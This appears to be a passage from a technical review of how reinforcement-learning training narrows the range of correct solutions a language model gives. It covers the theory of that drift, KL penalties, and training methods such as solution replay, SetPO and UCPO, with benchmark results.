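| 60% | 48% | 12% | 4:1 | 0.13 |
| 80% | 68% | 12% | 6:1 | 0.32 |
| 90% | 80% | 10% | 8:1 | 0.58 |
| 95% | 87% | 8% | 11:1 | 1 |
| 99% | 95% | 4% | 24:1 | 4 |
| 99.9% | 98.6% | 1.3% | 74:1 | 35 |

At 95 per cent accuracy, policy A has become policy B. Solution *b* becomes slightly more common at first, because both solutions gain probability from the wrong answer, but later it becomes less common.

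The drift slows as mistakes become rare. The log-odds grow at a rate of 0.12 at the start and only 0.04 at 95 per cent accuracy, even though the gap between the two probabilities has almost quadrupled by then. At perfect accuracy the drift would stop, but the imbalance would remain. A softmax policy only approaches perfect accuracy, so in theory the odds would grow without limit if training never ended.

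The lower the starting accuracy, the more the odds grow. If they start at 3:1, then by 95 per cent accuracy they reach about 4:1 when the policy starts at 90 per cent, 11:1 when it starts at 40 per cent, and 41:1 when it starts at 4 per cent. These figures follow from the equations because $e^{-z_i}$ falls at the same rate for every correct answer, so the difference in $e^{-z_i}$ between any two correct answers stays constant.

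A small lead grows more when each correct answer starts with a low probability, because the probabilities have further to rise. If policy A had started with probabilities of 0.21 and 0.19, the odds would have grown only from 1.1:1 to about 1.35:1 by the time accuracy reached 95 per cent. Now suppose a model guesses among 64 possible answers, 18 of them correct, and gives one correct answer 10 per cent more often than each of the others. By 95 per cent accuracy, that answer's share of the correct outputs grows from 6 per cent to nearly half.

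Under this model, problems that are hard at the start should lose the most variety. However, Lochab and colleagues cite an analysis that found the strongest concentration on easy problems, which may contradict this prediction.

### The theorems and their assumptions

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, prove the result for any rewards. If $a_i$ is the reward of answer *i* minus the policy's average reward, then

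$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j.$$

With rewards of 0 and 1, this reduces to the formula above for two correct answers. The proof assumes a single choice, a separate logit for each answer and exact gradient ascent in continuous time.

Sinha and colleagues call collapse "inevitable" and independent of regularisation and the optimisation algorithm, which is more than the theorem proves. Two equally likely correct answers stay equally likely under exact gradient ascent, although any disturbance separates them. Adding a KL or entropy term changes the objective and therefore the equation. The result also depends on the algorithm. The natural policy gradient, which corrects for how sensitive the probabilities are to each logit, raises the logits of all correct answers equally, so their odds relative to one another don't change.

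They also tested the idea on a grid with two equally rewarded destinations, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. GRPO reached both early in training but ended up at the 35-path destination in nearly 100 per cent of attempts, despite an entropy bonus meant to encourage exploration. This is good evidence that the effect can occur without any difference in reward. It also illustrates how an answer can gain an early advantage simply because many different outputs lead to it.

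Lochab and colleagues derive the equivalent result for GRPO without a KL penalty. With *K* attempts per problem, a learning rate η and a score $A^+$ for each correct attempt, the expected change in the log-odds per update is

$$\eta A^+ K(p_1-p_2).$$

They describe the divergence as accelerating, but $A^+$ shrinks as accuracy rises. If the score is the reward minus the group average, $A^+$ is roughly 1 − *P*, and the drift slows as in the table.

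They compare the process to Pólya's urn, in which each draw of a coloured ball adds another ball of the same colour. Both involve feedback, but it is stronger under softmax gradient ascent, where the leading answer's share of the correct outputs grows on average. In the classic urn, each colour's expected share stays constant and its actual share settles at a random value, so no colour need take over.

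d'Aliberti and colleagues extend the analysis to Dr. GRPO and MaxRL. For one problem and very small steps, both algorithms move the logits in the same average direction, but at different speeds. With groups of *G* attempts, the speeds relative to exact gradient ascent are

$$\text{Dr. GRPO: } \frac{G-1}{G}, \qquad \text{MaxRL: } \frac{1-(1-P)^{G-1}}{P}.$$

With 16 attempts, MaxRL moves about 15 times as fast as Dr. GRPO at 1 per cent accuracy and at almost the same speed at 95 per cent. The two algorithms should therefore have the same split between correct answers at any accuracy. If one correct answer starts ahead of all the others, accuracy and that answer's share of the correct outputs both approach 100 per cent over time. The analysis leaves out KL penalties, clipping, large steps, optimiser details and parameter sharing between answers.

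### What a group of sixteen attempts misses

Real training estimates the gradient from a few attempts. A solution with probability 0.01 appears at least once in a group of 16 about 15 per cent of the time:

$$1-(1-0.01)^{16} \approx 0.15.$$

In the other 85 per cent of groups, it gets no direct reinforcement, while any correct answers that appear become more likely relative to it. d'Aliberti and colleagues also prove that the expected size of the update to a solution's logit shrinks towards zero as the solution becomes rare.

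In the main ModeBench runs, the model made 128 attempts at each training problem. A solution whose probability stayed at 0.01 throughout would appear 1.3 times on average and would be missing from 28 per cent of runs. At a probability of 0.001, it would be missing from 88 per cent of runs.

Lochab and colleagues show that a solution is unlikely to recover from this loss once its probability is far below 1/*K*. They call the loss irreversible, but a rare solution can still appear in a later group. An unsampled solution can also gain probability, although they state that it must lose it. When training lowers the probability of a common wrong answer, some of the freed probability can go to correct answers that did not appear in the group, which is why solution *b* gained probability early in the table.

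Random sampling can also make a model favour one correct answer when it started with no preference. Sixteen attempts cannot divide evenly among six timetables, so some timetables will get more reinforcement than others. In a small simulation, Lochab and colleagues started GRPO with equal probabilities for the correct outputs, and chance determined which one came to dominate.

This process also slows as accuracy approaches 100 per cent. When all 16 attempts in a group are correct, each gets the average reward, so their scores are zero and nothing changes. That happens in 44 per cent of groups at 95 per cent accuracy and in 85 per cent of groups at 99 per cent accuracy.

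### What a KL penalty preserves

Some runs add a KL penalty, usually with the starting model as the reference model. The objective is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where the KL divergence measures how much the policy's probabilities differ from the reference model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A standard result gives the best possible policy:

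$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Two answers with the same reward have their probabilities multiplied by the same factor, so they keep the ratio they had in the reference model. With policy A as the reference and β = 0.30, the optimum is 95 per cent accurate, like policy B, but it gives *a* with probability 0.71 and *b* with probability 0.24, which is still 3:1. A weaker penalty raises accuracy further but doesn't change this ratio.

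Dymetman (2026) shows in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that as the penalty weight β approaches zero, the optimum approaches the reference model with its wrong answers removed and the probabilities of the rest scaled up. But when β is exactly zero, there is no penalty, and every way of dividing probability among the correct answers is equally good.

The same formula has led researchers to opposite conclusions. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that common settings make a concentrated policy the target of training. For equal rewards, this is true only if the reference model already concentrates on one correct answer, so their argument explains why RL with a KL penalty does not broaden a narrow model, but not why a varied model becomes narrower. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*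 (2025) argues that a KL penalty prevents collapse, because the optimum gives every answer some probability if the reference model does. But that probability may be only one in a million, in which case the answer is very unlikely to appear in ten samples.

A finite training run may also end far from the optimum. At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so the KL penalty exerts no pull and the odds drift as they would without it. The pull grows as the policy moves away, but it is weak when β is small. If policy A has become policy B and β is 0.001, the drift away from 3:1 is still about 120 times as strong as the pull back. The idealised policy would return to 3:1, but only once accuracy was so close to 100 per cent that the drift had almost vanished. Many runs, including Zhou and Li's PPO run on Countdown, have no KL penalty.

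The penalty also does little to discourage collapse. A policy that always answers *a* has a KL divergence from policy A only 0.29 nats higher than that of a fully correct policy that keeps the 3:1 split. At β = 0.001, the extra penalty equals the reward lost when accuracy falls by 0.03 percentage points. Dymetman argues that this small difference matters because a neural network may be unable to represent the ideal split exactly. In his example, one policy is 93 per cent correct and keeps the reference model's split among three correct answers, while another is 98 per cent correct but gives a single answer 88 per cent of the time. The concentrated policy scores higher on the objective once β falls below about 0.06. It is unknown how often this trade-off arises in large language models.

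Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Policy Optimization*, object to the penalty for a different reason. They argue that it works against the accuracy gains training is meant to produce, because it ties the policy to all of the reference model's probabilities, including those of wrong answers.

### Small differences in reward

The optimum is much less stable when rewards differ slightly. The ratio between two answers becomes

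$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\,e^{(r(y_1)-r(y_2))/\beta}.$$

The project page for *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* gives β = 0.001 as an example of weak regularisation. At that value, an extra reward of 0.01, perhaps for a shorter response, multiplies an answer's odds by about 22,000. If *b* received this bonus, the optimal odds would go from 3:1 in favour of *a* to more than 7,000:1 in favour of *b*.

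Such differences can exist even when every correct answer earns exactly 1, because some approaches fail more often than others. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) applies the same formula to whole strategies and derives a minimum share for the best one. When β = 0.001, a strategy that starts with a 10 per cent share and earns on average at least 0.005 more than any other has a share of at least 94 per cent at the optimum. A strategy that succeeds 99.5 per cent of the time has this advantage if no other succeeds more than 99.0 per cent of the time.

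The difference also matters without a KL penalty. A language model chooses its first step before it knows whether the attempt will succeed. If it takes step *i* with probability $p_i$ and then finishes correctly with probability $s_i$, gradient ascent changes the logit of that step at the rate

$$p_i(s_i-P).$$

Suppose a model starts a Countdown problem with subtraction 70 per cent of the time and with multiplication 30 per cent of the time. It reaches a correct answer in 50 per cent of the attempts that start with subtraction and 30 per cent of those that start with multiplication, so its overall accuracy is 44 per cent. Attempts that start with multiplication succeed less often than this average, so training makes multiplication a less likely first step, even though every correct solution that starts with it earns full reward. This effect may account for part of the lost access in Zhou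 and Li's Countdown run, and it does not require an initial preference for subtraction.

### Where the simple model may fail

A language model uses the same parameters to produce every token of every answer, rather than a separate logit for each answer. Reinforcing one solution can therefore also raise the probability of others that begin the same way or use a similar method. Training on one problem also changes the model's behaviour on others. Sharing parameters could therefore preserve a solution that never appears in a group, or spread one habit across thousands of problems. The split between correct answers on a fully solved problem can also still change as the model trains on other problems.

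Most solutions can be written in many ways, and training can make the wording uniform without changing which solution the model gives. It can also narrow the range of solutions while the wording stays varied. Lochab and colleagues handle this by letting each "answer" in their analysis stand for a cluster of outputs that use the same strategy, but these clusters lack the independent logits that the proof requires.

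Clipping has no effect on the first update from a new batch, because the policy has not yet changed. On later updates from the same batch, it blocks further increases once a sampled token's probability has risen by a set proportion. This can limit how quickly an already favoured solution becomes more likely, but it can also slow the learning of a rare solution that has just appeared.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes how fast the model's answers to each problem shift during training. With 15 correct attempts out of 16, each correct attempt gets a score of 0.26 under GRPO and 0.06 if the score is only the reward minus the average. For a single problem and very small steps, the division does not change the average direction of the update, so the odds at a given accuracy should be the same with or without it. Across many problems, it gives more weight to problems the model almost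 always or almost never solves. Because the problems share parameters, this can change which habits spread between them.

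## Training methods meant to keep several solutions

Ordinary RLVR has two properties that work against rare solutions. A correct solution that stops appearing among the model's attempts gets no more direct reinforcement, and one that does appear earns no more than another copy of the default solution. Some training methods change the first property by storing old solutions and practising them. Others pay extra for rare solutions, train towards a chosen distribution, or ask for several answers at once. (Zhou and Li's fine-tuning on several solutions and mixing of checkpoints changed neither property, and altering the order of a prompt needs no training at all.)

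### Replaying one example of each solution

d'Aliberti and colleagues give every training problem its own store of solutions, called a buffer. The model makes 16 attempts at a problem as usual. If the checker accepts an attempt and its solution is not yet in the buffer, the program stores the text. Further copies of that solution change nothing. A buffer holds at most 16 solutions and never drops one.

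After each group of attempts, the program picks one problem's buffer in a fixed rotation and trains the model to make all its examples more likely. For a problem *x* with *k* stored examples, the loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{1}{T_i}\ln \pi(y_i\mid x),$$

where $y_i$ is the stored example of solution *i*, $T_i$ is its length in tokens, and $\pi(y_i\mid x)$ is the probability that the model writes it. A solution that the model found once therefore gets as much practice as one it found five hundred times. The program adds this loss, with a small weight, to the loss of the ordinary algorithm. The combination with Dr. GRPO is called Re:Dr and the combination with MaxRL is Re:Max.

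The simple softmax model shows why this could help. Replay with weight λ changes the logit of each of *k* stored solutions at the rate

$$\lambda\left(\frac{1}{k}-p_i\right).$$

For a very rare solution this is close to λ/*k*, whereas the push from ordinary training shrinks to nothing. Adding replay to the earlier equation for the odds between two correct solutions, both of them stored, gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_1}{p_2} = (p_1-p_2)(1-P-\lambda).$$

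The odds become more uneven while the error rate 1 − *P* is above λ and even out once it falls below. d'Aliberti and colleagues also prove, for the same idealised model, that the probability of a solution in a fixed buffer never falls to zero.

The weight λ was too small for this equation alone to explain the results. It was only about 0.006 relative to the pull of Dr. GRPO, so the odds should keep widening until the model is right more than 99 per cent of the time. One possible reason replay works anyway is that Dr. GRPO often produces no update. It needs a group with both right and wrong attempts, and only 1.5 to 36 per cent of the smallest model's groups had both, depending on the task. Replay still supplies a signal for the other groups, and the optimiser, Adam, enlarges small updates when recent ones have also been small.

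### Replay against matched controls

Each control run collected the same kind of buffer as the replay run but did not learn from it. Both runs had the same number of updates and new attempts. The table gives the average differences between them after training on the first level of ModeBench.

| Model | Comparison | Problems solved within eight attempts | PCMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Re:Dr minus Dr. GRPO | +33.7 points | +0.294 |
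| Falcon3-1B | Re:Dr minus Dr. GRPO | +44.2 | +0.271 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Re:Dr minus Dr. GRPO | +27.9 | +0.134 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Re:Max minus MaxRL | +30.7 | +0.300 |
| Falcon3-1B | Re:Max minus MaxRL | +13.3 | +0.049 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Re:Max minus MaxRL | +15.4 | +0.088 |

The best evidence that replay widens a model's range of correct answers comes from graph colouring and PantryPlan. D'Aliberti and colleagues drew 64 new samples per problem and compared only problems that both models had solved at least twice. PCMD was higher with replay in all 60 comparisons by seed.

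Re:Max was run once on each of four tasks with Qwen2.5-7B. On graph problems, the model trained with Re:Max solved 82 per cent within eight attempts, compared with 40 per cent for MaxRL, and its PCMD was 0.35, compared with 0.06. On PantryPlan, accuracy hardly differed, and PCMD was slightly lower with replay. On MathIR, replay prevented the breakdown that left MaxRL with no correct answers, but PCMD was only 0.017, so the model had learned little more than one route per problem.

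The gains in accuracy are this large partly because the controls did so badly. After training with Dr. GRPO, the smallest model solved fewer graph problems in eight attempts than random guessing would. d'Aliberti and colleagues tried other learning rates, batch sizes and entropy bonuses for the controls, and kept the settings that solved the most problems on each task. This raised the share solved on graph colouring from 33 to 43 per cent, half of what random guessing achieves. Re:Dr's PCMD was higher than the tuned control's by 0.71 on graph colouring and 0.47 on PantryPlan. Giving the control 50 per cent more attempts did not help, whereas replay added only 2.4 per cent to training time.

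### Which part of replay matters

Replay both repeats old successes and gives different solutions equal practice. To separate these effects, d'Aliberti and colleagues trained a version of Re:Dr that stores only the first solution found for each problem. PCMD averaged 0.004 for the control, 0.218 with one stored solution and 0.372 with the full buffer. (These averages cover a different selection of runs from the table above.) More than half of the gain therefore came from practising a single solution per problem.

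Practising one solution per problem makes a model more varied, probably because the test uses new problems. The first solution found depends partly on chance, so the stored examples follow no single pattern across the training set, and the model does not learn one rule for picking an answer. The full buffer also raised the share of problems solved above the one-solution version's 70.7 per cent, but the size of the gain is unclear because the paper's figures for Re:Dr range from 74.8 to 79.6 per cent.

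Another test kept the whole buffer but weighted each solution by how often it appeared in new attempts. Equal weights produced 0.32 more solutions beyond the first in eight samples than these frequency weights did, with most of the gain on graph colouring, Countdown and PantryPlan. Equal weights made no measurable difference to the share of problems solved, though the interval runs from 12 percentage points worse to 14 better.

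An older replay method, RLEP, also repeats successes without balancing them. In d'Aliberti and colleagues' test with the smallest model, RLEP's fixed pool contained barely more than one solution per problem, so it had almost no variety to preserve. When they collected successes during training instead, RLEP's PCMD averaged 0.133, about a third of the way from the control's score to Re:Dr's.

### When an ingredient or colour disappears

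d'Aliberti and colleagues then tested whether the extra solutions are useful. They took four correct answers to a problem and withdrew one option, such as a colour or an ingredient. They used only withdrawals that ruled out at least one known solution but left another possible, and checked whether any of the four answers still worked. Because every model contributes four correct answers, higher accuracy gives no direct advantage.

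| Task | Re:Dr minus Dr. GRPO | Re:Max minus MaxRL |
|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | +19.7 points | +11.0 |
| PantryPlan | +9.8 | +6.6 |
| Countdown | +9.6 | +0.1 |
| Python | +7.7 | +5.7 |
| MathIR | +0.1 | +0.1 |

The pattern was similar with two options withdrawn, except that Re:Max did 4.9 points worse than MaxRL on Countdown. The near-zero result for MathIR is expected if the model can produce only one route, since four copies of that route all work or all fail.

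MathIR also illustrates the method's main limit, which d'Aliberti and colleagues acknowledge: replay keeps only solutions that sampling has found. The smallest model's buffers held an average of 1.15 to 6.88 solutions per problem, depending on the task. A Python problem has about 229 known solutions, so even a full buffer of 16 would hold only a small fraction of them. Replay also requires a program that can tell solutions apart during training. If the program checks only the final number of a maths problem, all correct derivations share one place in the buffer.

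### Extra reward for unusual attempts

Instead of storing solutions, one can pay more for an attempt that differs from the others in its group. *SetPO* does this by measuring how much variety the group would lose without each attempt. A separate embedding model turns each attempt into a list of numbers, and the similarity *k* between two attempts ranges from 0 to 1. For a set *S* of attempts, the diversity score is

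$$D(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{y\in S} -\ln\left(1+\hat m(y;S)\right),$$

where $\hat m(y;S)$ is the average similarity of *y* to the other attempts. The marginal credit of attempt *i* in group Ω, and its new training score, are

$$s_i = D(\Omega)-D(\Omega\setminus\{i\}), \qquad \hat A_i = A_i+\lambda s_i.$$

Suppose a group contains three copies of one timetable and one completely different timetable. The similarity is 1 between copies and 0 otherwise, so the group's diversity score is −0.38. The score would be −0.69 without the different timetable and −0.27 without one of the copies. The different timetable therefore gets a credit of +0.31, and each copy gets −0.11.

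Unusual wrong attempts also earn the credit. The embedding model compares whole texts without applying the equivalence rule, so it may score two explanations of the same solution as different, or two different Countdown expressions as nearly the same.

*SetPO* tested the method on Countdown with Qwen2.5-3B and then counted distinct correct answers.

| Training | Problems with at least two solutions | Average solutions on those problems |
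|---|---|---|
| GRPO, 3 attempts per problem | 321 | 2.1 |
| GRPO with SetPO, 3 attempts | 403 | 3.2 |
| GRPO, 7 attempts per problem | 351 | 2.3 |
| GRPO with SetPO, 7 attempts | 415 | 3.5 |

With seven attempts, the number of solutions beyond the first on these problems more than doubled, from roughly 460 to 1,040. SetPO with three attempts per problem found more than plain GRPO with seven, so SetPO's credit raised the count more than a larger group did. SetPO also solved more problems than GRPO, which raises the counts in both columns. The counts compare two trained models, so they don't show whether SetPO preserved the variety of the starting model or only lost less of it than GRPO did.

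### Rewarding an even split

Lochab and colleagues start by defining the policy they want, the uniform-correct policy, which gives only correct answers and gives each equally often. They prove that it is the safest choice if some answers may become unusable. In the exam example, if any two of the six timetables become unusable, a model that returns all six equally often is still right two thirds of the time. A model that always returns the same timetable is never right if that timetable is one of the two.

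They also claim that rewarding entropy over all outputs leads to exactly this policy if the entropy bonus is small enough. But it only comes close, because the best policy under this bonus always gives wrong answers some probability. With a bonus weight of 0.1, each correct output is about 22,000 times as likely as each wrong one, but a language model can write far more than 22,000 wrong outputs for every correct one, so wrong outputs can still be more likely in total.

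Their own algorithm, uniform-correct policy optimisation (UCPO), applies only to the correct attempts. It adds to GRPO a penalty that grows as the split between correct answers ($q_c$ in the earlier notation) becomes less even. The correct attempts in a group keep the same total score, but common ones get less of it and rare ones get more.

Lochab and colleagues tested UCPO on models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and five sets of mathematics problems. Pass@64 on AIME 2024 rose by up to 10 points, and the equations within correct responses became up to 45 per cent more diverse. Each AIME problem has one correct answer, so correct responses differ only in their working. Equation diversity is a less precise measure than counting how many solutions a model finds from a known set.

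### Counting how often an answer has appeared

Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, reward answers that have been rare over the whole of training. If *N*(*x*, *a*) is the number of times the model has given answer *a* to question *x*, the bonus is

$$b(x,a)=\min\left\{1,\sqrt{\frac{1}{N(x,a)}}\right\}.$$

The training objective adds *c* times this bonus to the usual score and subtracts a KL penalty. An answer seen once gets a bonus of 1, and one seen a hundred times gets 0.1. To stop the model from getting the bonus by writing arbitrary answers, the paper suggests leaving the tokens of the final answer out of the update, so that training changes only the reasoning that precedes the answer. A second version, batch exploration, penalises repeats within the current batch and is meant to produce varied answers when the model is in use.

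Song and colleagues count final answers rather than valid solutions, so on a question with one correct answer, every other answer that earns the bonus is wrong. The bonus can still help by making the model try new lines of reasoning, and they report better accuracy and less loss of diversity. On the exam timetable, where the final answer is itself the solution, the same bonus would directly favour timetables the model has seldom given. Song and colleagues also found that a loss of variety on solved problems spreads to unsolved ones, which the simple softmax model cannot represent because it treats each problem separately.

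### The methods on one benchmark

d'Aliberti and colleagues ran several of these methods on ModeBench with Qwen2.5-0.5B and five seeds. They added GAPO, which rewards correct attempts according to how rare their solution is within the group, and Semantic-MaxEnt, which gives a bonus to correct attempts whose solution has been rare so far. The latter resembles the bonus of Song and colleagues but ignores wrong answers.

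| Method | Average change in PCMD relative to Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|
| Re:Max | +0.320 |
| GAPO | +0.225 |
| SetPO | +0.066 |
| MaxRL | +0.020 |
| UCPO, RLEP and Semantic-MaxEnt | Less than +0.01 each |

Results differed widely between tasks, which the averages do not show. GAPO gained 0.65 on PantryPlan, the best result of any method on that task, and 0.34 on Countdown. SetPO gained 0.27 on PantryPlan. It also raised the share of Python problems solved within eight attempts from 34 to 83 per cent, but barely changed the variety of the solutions.

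Methods that reweight the current attempts cannot promote other solutions when all the correct attempts contain the same one. This could explain why UCPO and Semantic-MaxEnt gained so little, but GAPO has the same limitation and gained far more, so the strength of the reward probably matters too. d'Aliberti and colleagues used fixed settings for the competing methods and did not tune them for ModeBench, so the ranking shows more about how the methods perform at those settings than about what each could achieve.

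### Matching a distribution

A model can also learn to match a target distribution that gives every good solution some probability. *Flow of Reasoning* (2024) is an early attempt to do this for language models, using ideas from generative flow networks, which learn to produce each result with a probability proportional to its reward. If the reward is 1 for every correct solution and 0 for everything else, such a model would produce each correct solution equally often.

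*Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the two directions of KL divergence to explain the appeal of training toward a target distribution. Suppose the target gives two solutions half the probability each, but the model always returns the first. The reverse KL, from the model to the target, is only 0.69 nats, while the forward KL, from the target to the model, is infinite because the model gives the second solution zero probability. Training on forward KL should therefore preserve the second solution.

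One argument is that GRPO narrows answers because it implicitly minimises reverse KL to a target distribution that puts all its probability on the best solution. This explanation fits tasks where one solution is better than the rest. When all correct solutions earn the same reward, no single solution is best, so the narrowing must come from the training dynamics described earlier.

Forward KL would require samples from the target, which nobody has. Li and colleagues therefore compare probabilities only within the group of *G* attempts. The target share of attempt *i*, with reward $r_i$, and the model's own share are

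$$t_i=\frac{e^{r_i/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\alpha}}, \qquad u_i=\frac{e^{\phi_i}}{\sum_j e^{\phi_j}},$$

where $\phi_i$ is the attempt's average log-probability per token and α sets how strongly the target favours high rewards. Their algorithm, DMPO, replaces forward KL with a squared error, which is more stable, and adds it to the GRPO loss:

$$L = L_{\text{GRPO}}+\frac{\lambda}{G}\sum_i (t_i-u_i)^2.$$

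Two correct attempts have the same target share, so the loss pushes up whichever has the lower average log-probability per token. But equal averages do not mean equal frequencies. If one solution takes 10 tokens and another 100, and both average −0.1 nats per token, the model writes the first 37 per cent of the time and the second 0.005 per cent. When lengths differ, a perfect match therefore does not make the model sample in proportion to the exponentiated rewards, contrary to Li and colleagues' claim. As with UCPO, a solution missing from the group has no target share.

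DMPO was tested on optimisation problems such as finding short routes, where many solutions are valid but few are good. Solution quality, measured against near-optimal solutions from other programs, was 40.1 per cent under GRPO and 43.9 per cent under DMPO on text problems, and 38.4 and 43.1 per cent on problems with images. These gains are consistent with wider exploration, but they are indirect evidence of variety, since a model could also improve by always returning one better solution.

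### Holding the model to its starting point

The KL penalty discussed earlier is the simplest way to keep an existing distribution. d'Aliberti and colleagues added it to Dr. GRPO to train Qwen2.5-0.5B, with the initial model as the reference, and tested six values of β from 0.001 to 0.3. The results below compare the strongest setting with Re:Dr.

| Task and method | Solved within eight attempts | PCMD |
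|---|---|---|
| PantryPlan, KL penalty | 82.5% | 0.931 |
| PantryPlan, Re:Dr | 79.7% | 0.557 |
| MathIR, KL penalty | 20.7% | 0.099 |
| MathIR, Re:Dr | 81.6% | 0.039 |

The KL penalty beat replay on PantryPlan and on Python, where the starting model already produced varied solutions. On graph colouring, no value of β matched replay's combination of accuracy and variety. On average across the three tasks with enough data, models trained with a penalty strong enough to match replay's PCMD solved fewer problems than models trained with replay.

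The earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty suggests why the result depends on the task. At β = 0.3, that policy multiplies the starting odds of a correct answer by about 28. A model that starts at 28 per cent accuracy can reach 92 per cent, but one that starts at 1 per cent can reach only 22 per cent. A weaker penalty raises the accuracy the model can reach, but also allows the relative odds of different correct answers to drift further.

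The win on PantryPlan is also less impressive than it looks, because the starting model's answers there were about as varied as random guesses, and the penalty may mostly have preserved the guessing. With replay, PCMD on this task ended well below the starting model's, so replay slowed the narrowing but didn't prevent it.

### Several answers in one response

All of these methods still train the model to return one answer at a time. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, instead ask for *K* answers in a single response and count the correct ones. If $a_1,\dots,a_K$ are the answers and $\mathcal{Y}^*$ is the set of correct ones, the reward is

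$$R=\sum_{i=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}[a_i\in\mathcal{Y}^*].$$

A separate format reward requires the answers to differ. The model therefore earns as much reward for finding a second solution as for finding the first, unlike in ordinary RLVR. When a question has only one correct answer, training with this reward amounts to training for pass@*K*.

They trained Qwen3-8B with this reward and compared one of its responses, containing three answers, with three separate responses from a model trained to give one answer at a time. Two of their tasks have several correct answers. In DDXPlus, the model suggests diagnoses that fit a patient's symptoms. In MBPP, it writes short programs that must pass a set of tests.

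| Task and training | Correct answers per set of three | First answer correct | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDXPlus, single-answer training, three samples | 0.62 | 50% | 1,191 |
| DDXPlus, single-answer training, prompt asks for three | 0.67 | 42% | 695 |
| DDXPlus, multi-answer training | 0.79 | 42% | 677 |
| MBPP, single-answer training, three samples | 0.98 | 29% | 512 |
| MBPP, single-answer training, prompt asks for three | 0.95 | 35% | 695 |
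| MBPP, multi-answer training | 1.35 | 49% | 235 |

(For three separate samples, "first answer" means one of the three picked at random.) On DDXPlus, prompting the single-answer model for three diagnoses made 99 per cent of them distinct, so the prompt produced most of the variety and training mainly improved the quality of the diagnoses. On MBPP, the prompt did not help, while multi-answer training raised the number of distinct programs from 2.09 to 2.98 out of three. Puri and colleagues count two programs as distinct if their syntax trees differ. This rule is generous because small changes to the code can alter the tree without changing the method.

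When a model lists several answers in one response, it can use the earlier ones to avoid repeating itself. Separate samples are independent, so they show how often the model produces each solution when it isn't prompted for a different one. If a problem has six valid timetables and a model lists the same three in every response, it does well on a single request, but a hundred responses still cover only half of the solutions. Listing suits a user who wants a few options now, and it uses fewer tokens. A program that draws thousands of candidates needs the lists to vary between responses.

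### Whether variety costs accuracy

The RLVR reward does not itself force a choice between variety and accuracy, and the experimental results are mostly consistent with this. In Zhou and Li's experiments, fine-tuning on more solutions per Countdown problem raised both accuracy and coverage. On six sets of mathematics problems, SetPO raised the average pass@1 of a 7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO from 47.2 to 52.8 per cent.

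Most of the evidence for replay on ModeBench is the share of problems solved within eight attempts, which rises with variety even if single attempts get no better. d'Aliberti and colleagues measured single attempts on ordinary mathematics, where Re:Dr was more accurate than Dr. GRPO on all six benchmarks (53.7 against 47.0 per cent on MATH-500, for example). But the checker there accepts one final answer per problem, so those gains came from repeating past successes, not from balancing solutions. Adding replay to MaxRL made little difference on the four of these benchmarks they tested.

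Some methods hurt performance. A strong KL penalty kept the model from learning MathIR, and multi-answer training on DDXPlus lowered the accuracy of the first diagnosis by 8 points. Mixing in samples from an early Countdown checkpoint also lowered single-attempt accuracy. These losses seem to arise when a method keeps relying on an inaccurate model or splits effort across answers, rather than from variety itself.

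These conclusions rest on small models and on developers' tests of their own methods. The replay results come mainly from models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, and each ModeBench comparison with a 7-billion-parameter model was run only once. *SetPO* also trained a 32-billion-parameter model but evaluated it with pass@*k* on mathematics, which cannot show whether a larger model keeps more solutions to one problem.

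## Constraint puzzles: which correct answer becomes the usual one

A model that keeps giving one correct answer may have lost the ability to produce the others, or it may just be more likely to give that one. Recovering lost solutions would probably take more training, but if the model can still produce them, changing the prompt might be enough. Hou and Tang tried to tell these cases apart using puzzles with few enough solutions that they could steer a model towards each one. They also predicted, before sampling, which solution the models would give most often.

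They used 72 of the symbolic puzzles described earlier, in which five items each take a different one of five values, with 24 puzzles each for two, four and six solutions. In one of the two-solution puzzles, 16 exclusions leave these options:

| Item | Values left | One solution | The other solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | V1 or V3 | V1 | V3 |
| E2 | V1 or V5 | V5 | V1 |
| E3 | V2 or V5 | V2 | V5 |
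| E4 | V4 | V4 | V4 |
| E5 | V2 or V3 | V3 | V2 |

The value of E1 determines all the others. If E1 takes V1, E2 must take V5, which leaves only V2 for E3 and V3 for E5. If E1 takes V3, E5 must take V2, so E3 takes V5 and E2 takes V1. The prompt included a sentence allowing any assignment that fits the facts, but no request for variety.

The other 48 puzzles are the logic grids with some clues removed. They come from *ZebraLogic* (2025), a benchmark in which the solver uses clues to work out which name, nationality or favourite sport belongs to each house in a row. In one three-house example, the remaining clues determine everything except whether Eric or Peter loves soccer.

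The main tests covered three open-weight models, Qwen3-1.7B, OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct and gpt-oss-20b, with 32 samples per puzzle. Some tests also covered the larger gpt-oss-120b. All four are finished models.

### How strong the defaults are, and how often models share them

| Puzzles | Default solution's share of valid outputs | Share under uniform sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic, two solutions | 78–88% | 57% |
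| Symbolic, six solutions | 58–72% | 26% |
| Logic grids, four solutions | 65–78% | 35% |

The last column is the chance baseline described earlier. On the symbolic puzzles, every model's default was well above this baseline at every number of solutions. On the six-solution puzzles, Qwen3-1.7B's valid answers were about as varied as if it had chosen equally among 2.5 solutions.

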